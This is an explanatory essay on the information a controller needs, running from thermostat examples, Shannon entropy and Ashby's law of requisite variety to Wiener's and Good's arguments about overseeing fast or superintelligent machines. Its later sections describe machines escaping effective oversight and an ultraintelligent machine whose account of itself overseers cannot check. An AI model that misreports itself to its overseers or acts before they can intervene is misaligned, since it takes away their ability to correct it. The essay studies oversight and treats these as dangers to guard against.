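# Information requirements for controlling automated systems, from cybernetics to AI oversight

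## What does it mean to control a machine, and where does information come in?

Controlling a machine means choosing its inputs so that some part of its behaviour stays at, or moves to, a desired value despite outside influences. A controller can correct only the departures it detects soon enough to act on. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, took shape in the 1940s and turned that observation into theory. Control engineers and information theorists then worked out how much information a controller needs, how fast it needs it, and which measurements can provide it. People who supervise AI systems now face the same questions. Most of the vocabulary can be introduced with the example of a heated room.

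### A heater on a timer, a heater with a thermometer

Suppose someone wants to keep a room at 20°C. The room and its heater are the controlled system, which engineering papers call the plant. The controller decides how much heat to supply, and 20°C is the goal. Disturbances are outside influences that push the room away from the goal, such as cold weather and open windows. The output is the part of the room's behaviour that an observer can measure, here the thermometer reading. The state includes more than the output. It is all the facts about the room now that, with its future inputs, determine what it does next. The heat stored in the walls is part of the state, although the thermometer doesn't show it. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Claude Shannon (1948) expressed this distinction as two functions for any device with a finite memory. One gives the output from the present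 input and present state, and the other gives the next state from the same pair.

Suppose the room settles at the outdoor temperature plus one degree for every unit of heat. It is 5 degrees outside and a timer supplies 15 units, so the room stays at 20. This is open-loop control, which means acting by a fixed plan. If the outdoor temperature drops to −5, the timer still supplies 15 units, so the disturbance cools the room by the full 10 degrees, to 10.

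Closed-loop control adjusts an action based on measurements of its result. The heater keeps the 15 units as a base and adds 9 for every degree the room is below 20, or subtracts 9 for every degree above. When it is −5 outside, the room now settles at 19, because the one-degree shortfall adds 9 units, and the total of 24 raises the temperature from −5 to 19. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, give the general rule as u = K(r − y), where u is the correction, r the goal, y the output and K the gain, which is 9 here. This rule divides the effect of a lasting disturbance by 1 + K, so a 10-degree drop outdoors lowers the room temperature by one degree. Most household thermostats apply the same principle more crudely, by only switching the heat on or off.

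Feedback is the return of the measured result to the controller, and it is negative when the correction opposes the departure from the target. Asaro, in a historical essay on cybernetics, describes it as a circle of causes in which an action has an effect, and the effect prompts a new action calculated to shrink the remaining error. An open loop has no feedback. Wang and colleagues point out that its errors accumulate without limit unless the controlled system is stable by itself. A room is stable in that sense and just ends up cold, but a ship with its rudder lashed is not, because small pushes on its heading add up.

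The timer works only if someone has foreseen the weather, the insulation and the visitors, while the thermostat works without that knowledge. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the same point in *Cybernetics* (1948) about a ship's steering engine, where feedback makes the rudder follow the wheel more or less regardless of the load on it. The thermostat does, however, need a good measurement of the temperature at all times.

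### When the measurement goes wrong

If the thermometer sticks at 18, the controller keeps adding 18 units to its base of 15, and when it is 5 degrees outside the room climbs to 38. The timer would have held it at 20. A closed loop with a failed sensor is an unplanned open loop, and it can be worse than having no feedback. Wiener's medical parallel is tabes dorsalis, a form of syphilis that destroys the sense of where one's limbs are. The patient's muscles still work, but he cannot pick up a pencil unless he uses his eyes to guide his hand.

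A late reading causes a different problem. If the thermometer is accurate but its readings reach the controller an hour late, the controller corrects for conditions that may have passed. Someone opens a door, the room, which responds at once to any change, dips to 19, and it recovers when the door closes. An hour later the controller receives the 19, adds 9 units of heat and warms the room to 29. An hour after that it receives the 29 and shuts off the heat, so the room falls to the outdoor temperature and the next correction is enormous. Wiener worked out that in a loop with a pure delay like this one, the gain must stay below 1 or the swings grow. But any gain below 1 lets through more than half of the cold snap, whereas a gain of 9 let through a tenth. Real rooms warm gradually, which changes the figures, but a controller with stale information must still make weaker corrections.

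The third failure is a sensor in the wrong room. Suppose the thermometer is in the kitchen, the heater warms the kitchen and bedroom equally, and an oven adds three degrees to the kitchen alone. When it is 5 degrees outside, the kitchen settles at 20.3, close to the target of 20, but the bedroom is at 17.3, even though nothing is broken or delayed. A higher gain brings the kitchen closer to 20 by reducing the heater's output, which makes the bedroom even colder. This failure is the hardest of the three to detect from the controller's readings, because they are all accurate.

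The loop may also include a person. Wiener describes a railway signalman who sets switches and signals by pulling levers. He cannot assume that they have moved, since a switch may have frozen or a load of snow may have bent a signal arm. Each one therefore has a telltale in the tower that shows its actual position. Wiener likens this to the naval custom of repeating an order back to the officer who gave it, although a repeated order confirms only that the sailor heard it, not that he carried it out.

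Even a correct and timely measurement is useless if the controller doesn't use it. Wang and colleagues apply terms from control theory to AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a long task by calling tools such as a search engine or a compiler. In their scheme, the running text of the task is the state, the model's rule for choosing its next step is the controller, and the tool results are the feedback. They describe "feedback blindness", the tendency of models to repeat the same plan without using what the tool returned. Their paper is a position paper and the mapping is an analogy, but it fits this failure well, because the loop is open if the measurement arrives but doesn't affect the next step.

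### Measuring information

So far "information" has meant what a working thermometer supplies. Shannon's theory gives it a unit, the bit, which is the information in one choice between two equally likely alternatives, such as the toss of a fair coin. Two tosses have four equally likely outcomes and carry two bits, and three tosses have eight and carry three, so the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. If a room is equally likely to be at any temperature between 4 and 20 degrees, a thermometer reading that narrows it to a one-degree band picks one of sixteen possibilities and supplies four bits. A reading that narrows it to a half-degree band supplies five.

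When the possibilities are not equally likely, the measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is the average surprise over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. The surprise of each possibility is the logarithm of one over its probability. For a fair coin, the entropy is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads has zero entropy.

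Shannon set three conditions for a measure of uncertainty. It should vary continuously with the probabilities, increase with the number of equally likely options, and give the same result whether a choice is made all at once or in stages, with each later stage weighted by how often it occurs. He proved that only the formula above, up to the choice of unit, meets all three. He also remarked that his theory did not need the proof, and that the real justification for the definitions lay in their consequences.

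Control needs a second quantity, because a controller hardly ever sees the thing it cares about. It sees a report of it. Mutual information is the number of bits by which the report reduces uncertainty about the thing reported:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Let X be the result of a fair coin flip and Y the report of a sensor that is wrong one time in ten. Before the report, the entropy of X is 1 bit. After a report of "heads", the coin is heads with probability 0.9, so the remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, as computed above. The remaining entropy is the same after a report of "tails". The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits.

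Reports that are right nine times in ten each carry less than the 0.9 bits people tend to expect. Shannon gave the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. It delivers 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the recipient does not know which symbols are wrong, and identifying them would take another 81 bits a second. A line that gets half its symbols wrong delivers no information, since flipping a coin at the receiving end would get as many right.

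| The sensor is wrong | Uncertainty left (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 1 |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 time in 4 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 1 time in 2 | 1 | 0 |
| always | 0 | 1 |

The last row is correct. A sensor that is always wrong is as useful as a perfect one to anyone who knows that it is always wrong, just as a thermometer that reads exactly three degrees high is harmless once its owner has reset the dial. No fixed correction can undo the effect of the kitchen oven, because the oven goes on and off.

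Mutual information is always about something in particular. The kitchen thermometer may supply four bits about the kitchen and hardly any about the bedroom. Bits also don't measure importance. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", so a bit about whether the furnace is on fire counts the same as a bit about how a coin landed. Wiener used the opposite sign from Shannon. He counted information as the negative of entropy, which measures disorder, so for him information measured order.

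### From gun-laying to cybernetics

Much of this grew out of work on anti-aircraft fire. By the Second World War, aeroplanes flew at an appreciable fraction of a shell's speed, so a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to compute that position from the plane's past track. They found that the apparatus that best followed smooth curves was also the one most easily thrown into oscillation by small irregularities, and that the right compromise depended on the statistics of the flight paths. Wiener admits that the device came to little because the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special machinery for predicting curved flight. The mathematics remained useful in methods for separating signals from noise.

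The project also drew Wiener and Bigelow's attention to feedback, since the gunner and the pilot were both parts of the system. Feedback that is too strong makes a machine overshoot and swing back and forth, so they asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot when they reach for something. He said that some do, often after injury to the cerebellum. Wiener took this as a very significant confirmation. The symptoms closely matched the machine's behavior, though nobody had yet measured the feedback loop. The three published a joint paper in 1943, and in 1947 the group settled on the word cybernetics, from the Greek for steersman.

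*Cybernetics* and Shannon's paper both appeared in 1948. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956. Its opening (reproduced on the blog xirdalium's page *cybernetics*) names co-ordination, regulation and control as its themes. Ashby's law of requisite variety relates a controller's range of responses to the range of disturbances it faces. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman gave control theory much of its modern form, including the idea of observability, meaning that a system's state can be worked out from its outputs and known inputs. In the same year Wiener published an essay on whether people could understand a fast machine soon enough to stop it.

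Wiener used a division within electrical engineering to explain why he and others treated the control of guns and ships as a matter of messages. Power engineers are concerned with using energy economically, while communication engineers are concerned with reproducing a signal accurately. The signal may be the tap of a telegraph key or the turn of a ship's wheel, which has to reappear as the angle of a rudder. The engine that swings a gun turret uses a great deal of power, but whether the turret points the right way depends on the accuracy of the signal that reaches it. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that the problems of control and communication were inseparable. The pairing persisted in systems thinking. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, reports systems theorist Peter Checkland's view that communication and control were one of two pairs of ideas on which systems thinking rests.

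In the heated room, for example, doubling the heater's power lets the room get hotter but doesn't correct for a stuck thermometer. Power is still a limit, though. If the heater can add only ten degrees and the room needs more than that, the room will stay too cold even with a perfect thermometer.

### What state is it in, and what is it aiming at?

A controller sometimes has to act on a system to get information about it. Wiener's example is a driver on an icy road who gives the steering wheel small, quick turns, too slight to cause a skid, to feel how the car responds. The driver learns how the car will handle on that road, which is a fact about its present condition. Other machines have goals of their own, and a controller may not be able to tell what those goals are from the machine's present condition.

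A room's temperature and heat supply at one moment do not show how its heater is controlled. When it is −5 outside, the room is at 19 and the heater supplies 24 units. The thermostat described earlier would produce these values with its dial at 20, but so would a thermostat with a very high gain and its dial at 19, or a timer fixed at 24 units, which has no goal for the room. When the outdoor temperature returns to 5, the first room goes to 20, the second stays at 19 and the third rises to 29. Conversely, as the stuck thermometer showed, a person who knows that the dial is at 20 still does not know the room's temperature.

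A thermostat's dial is a physical part of it, so a complete account of the thermostat's state includes its goal, which can be read from the dial. This helps much less with a machine that has no dial, or with an opponent. Wiener's gunners could measure a plane's position and speed, but to predict where it would go next they also relied on what the pilot wanted. A pilot with a mission flies as straight as he can, because every curve keeps him longer in a dangerous region. Once the first shell has burst he will probably zigzag, even though the plane's position and speed at that instant are the same as if the shell had not burst.

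## What did Wiener think people must know to stop a machine in time?

Wiener had studied how a machine could help gunners predict a person's actions. By the end of the 1950s he was more concerned about people having to predict what machines would do. He lectured on the subject in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). It begins with an opinion he attributes to the man in the street, that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people concluded from this that a machine must always stay under the control of its makers, who can step in at any moment and change what it does.

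Wiener rejects that conclusion, though he grants that people may well be unable to build a machine whose behaviour they could never understand. He objects that understanding it may take longer than the machine needs to finish its task, or may take generations, and by then even correct criticism would be useless. This can happen with a machine that is faster than its makers but no more intelligent.

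He illustrates this with a car. By the time a driver has seen a wall and reacted to it, the car may already have hit it. At 20 metres a second, a driver who takes a second and a half to react covers 30 metres before touching the brake. If he first sees the wall at 25 metres, he will hit it before he brakes, however good the brakes are.

### A program that beat its author

Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. In the simplest game-playing programs, the programmer gives each feature of a position a fixed weight. The program adds up the weighted features for every legal move and plays the one with the highest total. An opponent who finds a trick that beats such a program can use it forever. A learning program also keeps a record of past games. From time to time it stops playing, works out which weights would have best fitted the winning games, and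 uses those from then on.

In his later book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener gives sample weights for three features: command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. The weights could be 9, 4 and 4, or 10, 3 and 2. Suppose one move gains two units of command, while another gains one unit of command, one of mobility and two pieces. Under the first set of weights, the moves score 18 and 21, so the program chooses the second move. Under the second set, they score 20 and 17, so it chooses the first. The games it played, and therefore partly its opponents, have changed its choice without anyone rewriting the program.

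In the 1960 essay, Wiener wrote that such programs could clearly outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. That conclusion is too strong, because Samuel's program could only make legal moves on a board, and he could still switch it off after losing to it. Wiener is more careful in the book, where he explains that Samuel was no expert at checkers and was able to beat the program again after a little more instruction and practice.

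In the book, Wiener keeps a narrower claim, that Samuel had not foreseen all of the program's new habits. Otherwise, he argues, Samuel would have had no trouble beating it. But a program with fixed weights can beat its author by calculating further ahead than he can, even though he chose every weight. Learning adds to the difficulty, because the author no longer knows the weights unless he looks, and even then he may not know why they have those values.

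Wiener thought the same would happen wherever people programmed machines by letting them learn. The method tends to leave people without "an effective understanding" of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions, or of the "real tactical intentions" of many of its operations. In checkers this matters little, because the worst outcome is a lost game. Wiener was thinking of harm outside the game, which people have to foresee while the machine is still running and they can still prevent it.

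### Knowing when to use the switch

In a 1951 passage that Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Alan Turing supposes that people could keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". This assumes that somebody knows which moments are strategic. Wiener's essay, which came some years later, is about how people would recognize those moments.

Wiener writes that human action is feedback action, so the power to change a machine's course is not enough to avoid a disaster. People may lack the information they need to know when to use it. He returns to the patient with tabes dorsalis, which he here calls locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand up because he cannot sense whether he is about to fall. In the 1960 essay, the patient represents the overseer, the person responsible for supervising the machine and able to stop it. An overseer who has a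 working off switch but doesn't know what the machine is doing is like the patient, who has muscles but cannot sense his body's position.

The sorcerer's apprentice has a different problem. He orders a broom to fetch water, and it fetches so much that he is close to drowning when his master returns. He can see the flood, but he does not know the words that stop the broom. Wiener remarks that the apprentice might have drowned before finding them if he had needed to search his master's library.

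In Wiener's example, a factory owner programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity. He can stop production on any day, but he goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The example is useful because nothing in it happens especially fast. Suppose the factory makes 50,000 bottles a day and sells 40,000. After six months, it has a surplus of about 1.8 million bottles. A weekly stock count would have revealed the problem when the surplus was 70,000.

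Wiener gives no formula, but in all of these cases people must notice the problem, work out what to do and do it before the damage is beyond repair. A faster machine usually leaves them less time, and a slow report or a machine that is hard to understand uses up more of it. Control theorists later worked out how fast the data must arrive for some kinds of system.

Wiener saw the problem as one of two time scales. He wrote that a person and a machine working at very different speeds "do not gear together without serious difficulties", whichever is faster. His example of a slow process is science, in which fifty years are like a day in a person's life. An individual scientist sees only a small part of it. He may believe that science serves the human ends he cares about, but he needs to keep re-examining that belief and can do so only in part. This differs from the usual worry that an overseer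 reacts too slowly, because the scientist may die before the results come in.

Wiener also makes a weaker argument about obedience. He says slave owners wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to be useful and also completely subservient, but that the two do not go together. He thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. He expected machines to come closer to dominance too as they became more capable, although he thought the human brain would long remain better at some higher level of reasoning. But a Greek slave had wishes that conflicted with his master's, and Wiener gives no evidence that the checkers program had wishes of its own. The comparison works better as a point about dependence, because a master who cannot follow his slave's reasoning has to take the slave's advice on trust, whatever the slave wants.

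### The purpose put into the machine

The essay recounts a series of folk tales in which magic grants exactly what people ask for. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a payment from the factory where a machine has just killed his son. Wiener concludes, in the essay's best-known sentence, that people must make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

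This is only the second half of Wiener's sentence. The first half limits the warning to machines we cannot effectively interfere with once we have started them, because they act so quickly and irreversibly that "we have not the data to intervene before the action is complete". In that situation, the purpose has to be right from the start. This condition makes the sentence about information as well as choosing goals carefully. It also points to a second way of avoiding harm, which is to get enough data back, soon enough, to correct the machine while it is running.

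Wiener's argument involves two flows of information. The first goes from the person to the machine and specifies the purpose. Just before the famous sentence, Wiener says that people must expect unsatisfactory results if this communication is incomplete. The second goes from the machine to the person and shows what the machine is doing. If this second flow works well, the instructions can be somewhat incomplete, because the person can add to them later. The factory owner's instruction was bad, but with weekly stock counts it would have cost him a week's surplus rather than his business.

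Wiener's worst case is nuclear war, where neither flow works. He thought someone would probably use learning machines to decide when to press the button. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, since enough experience to train it "would probably see humanity already wiped out". Its designers would have to train it on a war game with rules for who wins. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country's survival. The designers could not have discovered the mistake from an earlier real war, and they would have no time to correct it once the machine had acted.

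### What the 1964 book adds

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener says people usually get what they want by comparing their progress at intermediate points with what they had expected. People are then part of the feedback loop themselves, so they can change course while there is still time. A catastrophe becomes much more likely when the whole loop runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. The designers then have to foresee every step, whereas they would normally look a certain distance ahead and think again as difficulties arose. Wiener would not want to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle for taking over when he saw a tree coming, and the handle is useful because the passenger can see the road ahead.

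He also discusses failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. A pump about to break down, for example, should empty itself rather than explode. He says this technique works well against a danger people already understand but has very little value against one they have not recognised. Overseers must therefore also know what to measure, a requirement that was less clear in 1960. Otherwise, they may miss a danger even with plenty of time and accurate instruments.

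Wiener's remedy was to bring a person in earlier. Linguists could not write down rules for a good translation, so he proposed that an expert translator act as critic to a translating machine. While the translation is still in progress, the machine can offer several versions of each sentence for the critic to choose from. He wanted the same arrangement in medicine, where a machine may pick out the facts that matter for a diagnosis but need not complete the diagnosis without the doctor.

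Wiener suggests a test for someone who cannot read the output. One machine translates an English text into Danish, and a second, independent machine translates it back. An English reader then judges whether the result is equivalent to the original. Wiener calls this test necessary but perhaps not sufficient. If both machines have the same wrong entry in their dictionaries, the English comes back perfect even though the Danish is wrong.

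The book also describes a way to find out what an unknown machine does without opening it. An engineer feeds random electrical noise into the machine, compares its output with the outputs of known devices, and builds a copy from the results. Given enough time, the noise will resemble any possible input, so the machine's response to it shows how the machine would respond to anything. This is a problem for an overseer in a hurry, because rare inputs take the longest to appear. Wiener also assumes that the machine performs one definite, stable operation, but he says that a learning checkers program continually transforms itself into a different machine.

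An overseer who has all the data he needs may still prefer not to look at them. Wiener suspected that some people like to hand dangerous decisions to a machine they cannot fully understand but presume to be objective, because doing so relieves them of responsibility. He compared this to issuing blank cartridges to some members of a firing squad.

Later readers have not always emphasized the same points as Wiener. The Marginalian (2019) quotes a passage from the book about a machine of which people "must ask the right questions in advance", and reads it mainly as a point about moral subtleties that programmers can hardly put into rules. That reading is fair but leaves out the passage's other point, that people must ask these questions without fully understanding how the machine will reach its answers. The newsletter Pessimists Archive presents Wiener as a forerunner of Geoffrey Hinton and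 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who are both well known for warning about AI. It opens its account of the 1959 lecture with the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to rule over people. Wiener took Butler seriously, but his argument about time would hold even if Butler was wrong.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he defends the opinion that Wiener had attacked. He writes that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are ones the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also wrote. According to Samuel, anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human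 will is an illusion.

This is a good reply to the comparison with slaves, since a machine whose only aims come from its programmer, directly or by derivation, is not much like a Greek philosopher who resents being enslaved. But it explains only where a machine's intentions come from, and Wiener's argument about time was about whether anyone knows those intentions before the machine acts on them. A person can write a rule without knowing everything that follows from it. Both men are right about the bottle factory. Every surplus bottle follows from the owner's own instruction to maximise production, as Samuel would say, and the owner still goes bankrupt. Wiener gives a similar answer in *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he grants that the designer built in the program's unexpected intelligence "in one sense", but denies that the designer must have foreseen the habits that came out of it.

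Samuel's phrase "put in" is also too broad, because it covers more than the programmer's intentions. His checkers program adjusted its weights based on the games it had played, and its opponents chose half the moves in those games.

Samuel did not change his mind. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wrote that artificial intelligence is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981 he drafted a review of one of Wiener's older papers for the mathematician P. R. Masani. In the drafts, Samuel (1981) accuses the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Yet he approves of what Wiener wrote in 1952, that the danger from machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any will of theirs. The bottle factory fits that description, so the two men agreed more than Samuel's tone suggests. Samuel does not discuss the question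 of time in the drafts. He mentions in one of them that computers are a million times faster than the brain, but he lists this as an advantage.

### Good's condition

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) assumed that an ultraintelligent machine would be built on vast artificial neural circuits. A passage that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces in full defines it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

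People often drop the condition when they repeat the claim, which turns a conditional prediction into an unconditional one. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* ends the sentence with a full stop after "need ever make". A page at Roanoke College also stops there, although it then quotes the writer James Barrat as saying of control that "the machine will have to tell us itself". *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, includes the condition.

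The condition also changes where the information comes from. Wiener's overseer learns about the machine by watching it or by counting bottles, while Good's learns from the machine itself. A railway signalman who doubts the telltale in his tower can walk down the line and look at the switch, but people who doubt an ultraintelligent machine's account of itself may have no comparable check, since the machine is better than they are at every kind of reasoning they could use. Whether its account is true then depends on the machine's purpose. Wiener had offered two ways to avoid harm, getting the purpose right or having the data to intervene. If the machine is the only source of the data, being able to intervene also depends on getting the purpose right.

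In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1965 he was asking for a machine that is both cleverer than anyone and docile, which is close to the combination Wiener had said could not exist in its complete form. Neither man proved his case. Wiener had only the analogy with slavery, and Good did not explain how to make such a machine docile. Docility would not be enough, because people could still be too late to stop a machine if its honest explanation took them a year to follow.

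## How much information does control take?

Wiener and Good discussed what people would have to know to control a fast or clever machine, but neither said how much. Ashby had already offered a way to measure this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. His law of requisite variety sets a minimum number of different responses a controller needs, which implies a minimum amount of information. Some later writers have drawn the much stronger conclusion that people cannot control a machine more complex than themselves.

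### A game on a table

Ashby treats control as a game between a disturbance and a controller, which he calls the regulator. The disturbance determines the row of a table, and the controller chooses a column based on that row. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome. The controller's goal is to keep outcomes within a small acceptable set.

Such a table can describe the heated room. Suppose that without heating, the weather leaves the room a whole number of degrees below the target, from 0 to 8, and that the heater has three settings, which add 0, 3 or 6 degrees. Each cell shows how many degrees below the target the room ends up, and a negative number means it is too warm.

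| Shortfall without heating | Add 0 | Add 3 | Add 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The controller does best by adding nothing in the top three rows, 3 degrees in the middle three and 6 in the bottom three. The room then ends up 0, 1 or 2 degrees short, so nine disturbances lead to only three outcomes. No strategy can produce fewer. With only three settings for nine rows, the controller must use at least one setting in three or more rows, and those rows lead to different outcomes because no number appears twice in a column.

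In general, the number of outcomes cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby called such a count variety. Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction, so 3.17 bits of disturbance minus 1.58 bits of response leaves about 1.58 bits, or three outcomes. Ashby's "picturesque" version of this rule, "only variety can destroy variety", appears in the Cybernetics Society's collection of his aphorisms.

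The argument requires that different disturbances give different outcomes under any one response. The heater meets this condition because a fixed amount of heat shifts every shortfall equally. A computer's reset button does not, because the button returns the computer to the same starting point whatever state it was in. A single response therefore deals with thousands of disturbances.

Passive protection also changes the count. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term, K, for buffering, which absorbs disturbances before the controller has to respond. Suppose insulation lets through only a third of the cold. The nine shortfalls now run from 0 to 2⅔ degrees, and a gauge that rounds down to whole degrees shows three different values. K is therefore log₂(9/3), or 1.58 bits, and a heater with three settings, adding 0, 1 and 2 degrees, can bring every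 reading to zero. The answer depends on the gauge's precision, since the nine shortfalls still differ slightly, and on the goal. If the occupants do not mind being two degrees short, the original heater was good enough.

A controller can meet the minimum and still fail. A heater with a thousand settings that warm a room by between 0 and 1 degree has far more variety than one with three settings, but it cannot make up the difference when the room is 8 degrees too cold.

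### What the controller has to know

So far the controller has known exactly which row the disturbance falls in. Suppose instead that it has all nine settings but knows only whether the day is mild, cool or cold, with each label covering three rows. It can match only one setting to each label and can't tell when to use the other six, so three outcomes remain at best, as they did when it had three settings and full knowledge.

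Entropy and mutual information cover both cases. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome:

H(E) ≥ H(E|R)

H(E|R) = H(D|R)

H(D|R) = H(D) − I(R;D)

The first line holds because learning the response cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the outcome. The second is Ashby's condition: once the response is fixed, each disturbance has its own outcome, so uncertainty about one equals uncertainty about the other. The third is the definition of mutual information. Together they give

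H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − I(response; disturbance)

If the nine shortfalls are equally likely, the disturbance has 3.17 bits of entropy. With three settings, the response can carry at most 1.58 bits about the disturbance, which leaves at least 1.58 bits of uncertainty in the outcome.

A controller that picks one of the three settings at random uses just as many responses, but they carry no information about the weather. The room can end up anywhere from 6 degrees too warm to 8 degrees too cold, and the entropy of the outcome rises to 3.78 bits, which is worse than if the heater had been left alone.

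Entropy is an average, so it can hide the rare cases that matter most to an overseer. Suppose the shortfall is zero on 99 days in 100, and on the remaining day it is equally likely to be any of the other eight values. The entropy of the disturbance is then only about 0.11 bits, but holding the target on that one day still requires choosing correctly among eight other settings. Similarly, the supervisor of a machine that rarely fails may need very little information on average but a great deal when it does fail.

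### Ashby and Shannon's Theorem 10

Shannon's noisy line needed extra bits to identify its errors, and Theorem 10 of his 1948 paper generalises this. A second channel that carries corrections to the receiver can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if and only if its capacity at least equals the uncertainty that the noise leaves about the message.

Ashby matched Shannon's noise to the disturbance and Shannon's correction channel to the controller. The message is a constant, because a controller that holds a room at 20 degrees is meant to deliver the same value in any weather. He concluded that a device's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

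Comparing how much information each part can carry helps locate the weak point in a supervisory arrangement. A room may have an excellent thermometer and a heater with hundreds of settings, but if the only wire between them carries one bit a day, that wire limits what the controller can do.

Shannon's theorem implies that a channel too small to carry the corrections is also too small for the controller. The other half of the theorem, which guarantees that a large enough channel will succeed, applies less well to control because it relies on encoding long stretches of data together, which means waiting for the data. That delay is often acceptable when reading a message, but it may be too long when heating a room on a cold night.

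### When one action can do more

Ashby's condition rules out actions like the reset button, which bring many states to one. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit that also covers such actions:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

X is the state of the controlled system before the controller acts, C is the state of the controller, and ΔH is the number of bits by which control reduces the entropy of the system's state. The first term on the right is the most entropy that open-loop control, which acts without observing the system, can remove. Each bit of information the controller gathers about the system therefore lets it remove at most one bit beyond that maximum.

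The first term depends on the kinds of action available. An action that only rearranges the states, such as swapping two of them, leaves entropy unchanged. An action that sends several states to the same state can reduce entropy without any measurement. An unreliable action that spreads each state over several possibilities increases entropy. If all the available actions are of this last kind, the first term is negative, and the controller has to gather information just to keep entropy from rising.

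The original proof treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed system whose total entropy stays constant. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) gives a later proof that is easier to follow. Once the controller has taken its reading, it acts like an open-loop controller facing a narrower range of possible states. Whatever the reading, its action can remove at most ΔH(open) of entropy, so the remaining entropy is on average at least H(X|C) − ΔH(open). Ignoring what can be inferred about the result from the controller's state can only raise the remaining entropy, so this minimum still holds. Subtracting the minimum from the starting entropy, H(X), gives the limit above.

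The 2004 paper states explicitly that ΔH(open) must be the maximum over every possible starting distribution, including ones narrower than the actual one. A tray with four boxes shows why. A marble is equally likely to be in any of the boxes, so its position has 2 bits of entropy. One action moves a marble in box 2 to box 1 and leaves a marble in any other box where it is. The other action first swaps the contents of boxes 1 and 2 with those of boxes 3 and 4, then does the same thing. If the action is chosen without looking at the marble, either one leaves it in box 1 with probability 1/2 and in boxes 3 and 4 with probability 1/4 each. The marble's position then has 1.5 bits of entropy, so either action removes only half a bit.

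A sensor that reports which pair the marble is in gives the controller 1 bit, which is enough to always get the marble into box 1. That removes 2 bits, although half a bit plus 1 bit is only 1.5. The theorem still holds, because the push removes a full bit when the marble is already known to be in the right pair.

### One bit, with a good sensor and a poor one

Touchette and Lloyd give the example of a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that tries to bring it to 0 by leaving the state alone or flipping it. Neither action merges the two states, so open-loop control cannot remove any entropy. If the states are equally likely at the start, flipping without measuring the state leaves them equally likely.

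A perfect sensor supplies 1 bit. The controller flips the state when the sensor reads 1, so the system always ends at 0 and its entropy falls from 1 bit to zero, the most the theorem allows. If the sensor errs one time in ten, the same rule leaves the system in the wrong state one time in ten, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, as with the sensor that reported coin flips. Control has removed 0.53 bits, all the information the sensor supplied.

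With an error-prone sensor, the controller reaches the limit only if the two states were equally likely to begin with. For example, if 90 of 100 components are already in the right state, the same sensor flags, on average, 9 of the 10 faulty ones and 9 of the 90 good ones. Flipping all 18 repairs 9 and spoils 9, so 10 are still wrong.

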